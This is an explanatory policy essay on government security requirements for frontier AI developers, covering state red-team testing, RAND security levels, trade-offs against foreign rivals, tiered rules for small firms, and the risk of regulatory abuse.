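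The government can also test a developer's network by attacking it as a foreign intelligence service would. Its test teams, usually called red teams, can draw on secret intelligence about how states operate. They can also take longer than commercial testers, who typically spend two or three months on a test. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, once spent eight months testing the defences of a single federal agency. The extra time matters because a state can wait for somebody to make a mistake. Some defence contractors and operators of essential services already get free government tests.

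These teams are scarce, and CISA's teams lost staff in early 2025. Developers may also be wary of letting them test their systems, particularly if the results go to a regulator, as Mitch and colleagues propose for mandatory standards. A security chief who expects to be fined for every vulnerability the testers find has reason to steer them away from the weakest systems. It might work better if one agency tested developers in confidence and gave them time to fix problems, and another ran the tests used to enforce the standards. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with exercises in which the government's attackers and the company's defenders work together.

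Finally, a state can pay for research and help write standards. Mitch and colleagues compared RAND's 126 measures for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance. They found that several measures had no detailed standard, including some ways of monitoring how people use the weights and regular practice attempts to steal them. A company that follows only established standards could miss these measures. Meserole's forum argues that new AI capabilities don't require new security practices, since access controls, monitoring and regular testing matter everywhere, but that is probably right only for defence against criminals.

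### Slower research and foreign rivals

Opponents of mandates argue that strict security rules slow research, but only for developers in the country that imposes them. If American developers have to test and sign every program and their Chinese competitors don't, Chinese developers may catch up.

A security rule that applies to all American developers keeps them from losing ground to each other, but it could still let foreign competitors catch up. Weak security can also shrink the American lead, because competitors can steal models. Suppose that American developers are six months ahead, that a rival has a 50 percent chance of stealing their best model, and that the theft would wipe out the lead. Their average lead would then be three months. If a security rule delayed them by one month but cut the chance of theft to 10 percent, their average lead would be 4.5 months. With that reduction in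 theft, the rule would leave them further ahead on average unless it delayed them by more than about 2.7 months.

These numbers are invented, and they favour the rule by assuming that a theft would erase the country's whole six-month lead. A state with too few chips couldn't catch up completely by stealing a model. If the country lost only two of the six months to a theft, a one-month delay would leave it slightly worse off than no rule. The argument about foreign rivals therefore depends a good deal on what those rivals could do with the weights.

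*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 opinion post, suggests a narrower rule that would slow less work. Companies would hold an internal model to a higher standard, about SL4, if it posed more danger than their best public model, for example because it lacked safeguards. This would spare the products that millions of customers use, but it might burden researchers heavily, since they work with some of these internal models every day. The post therefore urges companies to ask their staff what controls they could accept before designing them.

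### Small developers

Security rules can burden small companies most, as they do in defence work. Mitch and colleagues propose tiered rules to avoid this in AI.

In the study's example, even developers in the lowest tier would have to meet basic controls, which the study suggests could match SL3. According to the December 2026 report, OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below that level. A start-up with a small model and ten employees could hardly do better. It would make more sense to ask such a company for ordinary precautions against amateurs and save SL3 for models that a criminal group would go to some trouble to steal.

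Computing power is also an imperfect way to assign models to security tiers. At the rate of progress described earlier, a developer could use 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match a model trained with 10^26 operations 16 months before. The newer model would fall in a tier that doesn't require defence against states, but if the older one could help someone make a weapon, the newer one probably could too. A regulator could lower the threshold over time, but then the strictest rules would apply to smaller and smaller companies. Testing what each model can do would be slower than counting operations but would reflect the danger better.

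### Government control

A regulator that can stop a company from training its models could use security as a pretext in some other dispute with the company. Events in 2026 make this fear understandable. According to SecureWorld, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the label "Orwellian". CAISI's newly appointed director lost his job after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic.

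Mitch and colleagues would give major enforcement decisions to a five-member board, which the president would appoint and the Senate confirm. That gives companies some protection, though less if the president and the Senate majority share the same grievance against a company. A law could protect developers further by publishing which attackers each tier must withstand, giving developers a deadline for repairs, and letting them challenge a suspension in court before it takes effect, except in an emergency.

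Even if no law sets security requirements, a government can still cancel contracts, withhold intelligence or put pressure on a developer's suppliers, without having to state what the developer did wrong. The Pentagon, for example, did not need a general AI security law to label Anthropic a risk.

Officials may also know too little to write good rules for such a fast-changing technology. One review found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plants considered the standards irrelevant. A rule that specifies the kind of attacker a developer must withstand stays useful longer than a list of approved software, because the developer can change its defences as methods improve. But the regulator then needs testers who can imitate that attacker, and people with those skills can often earn much more working for the companies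 they would be testing.
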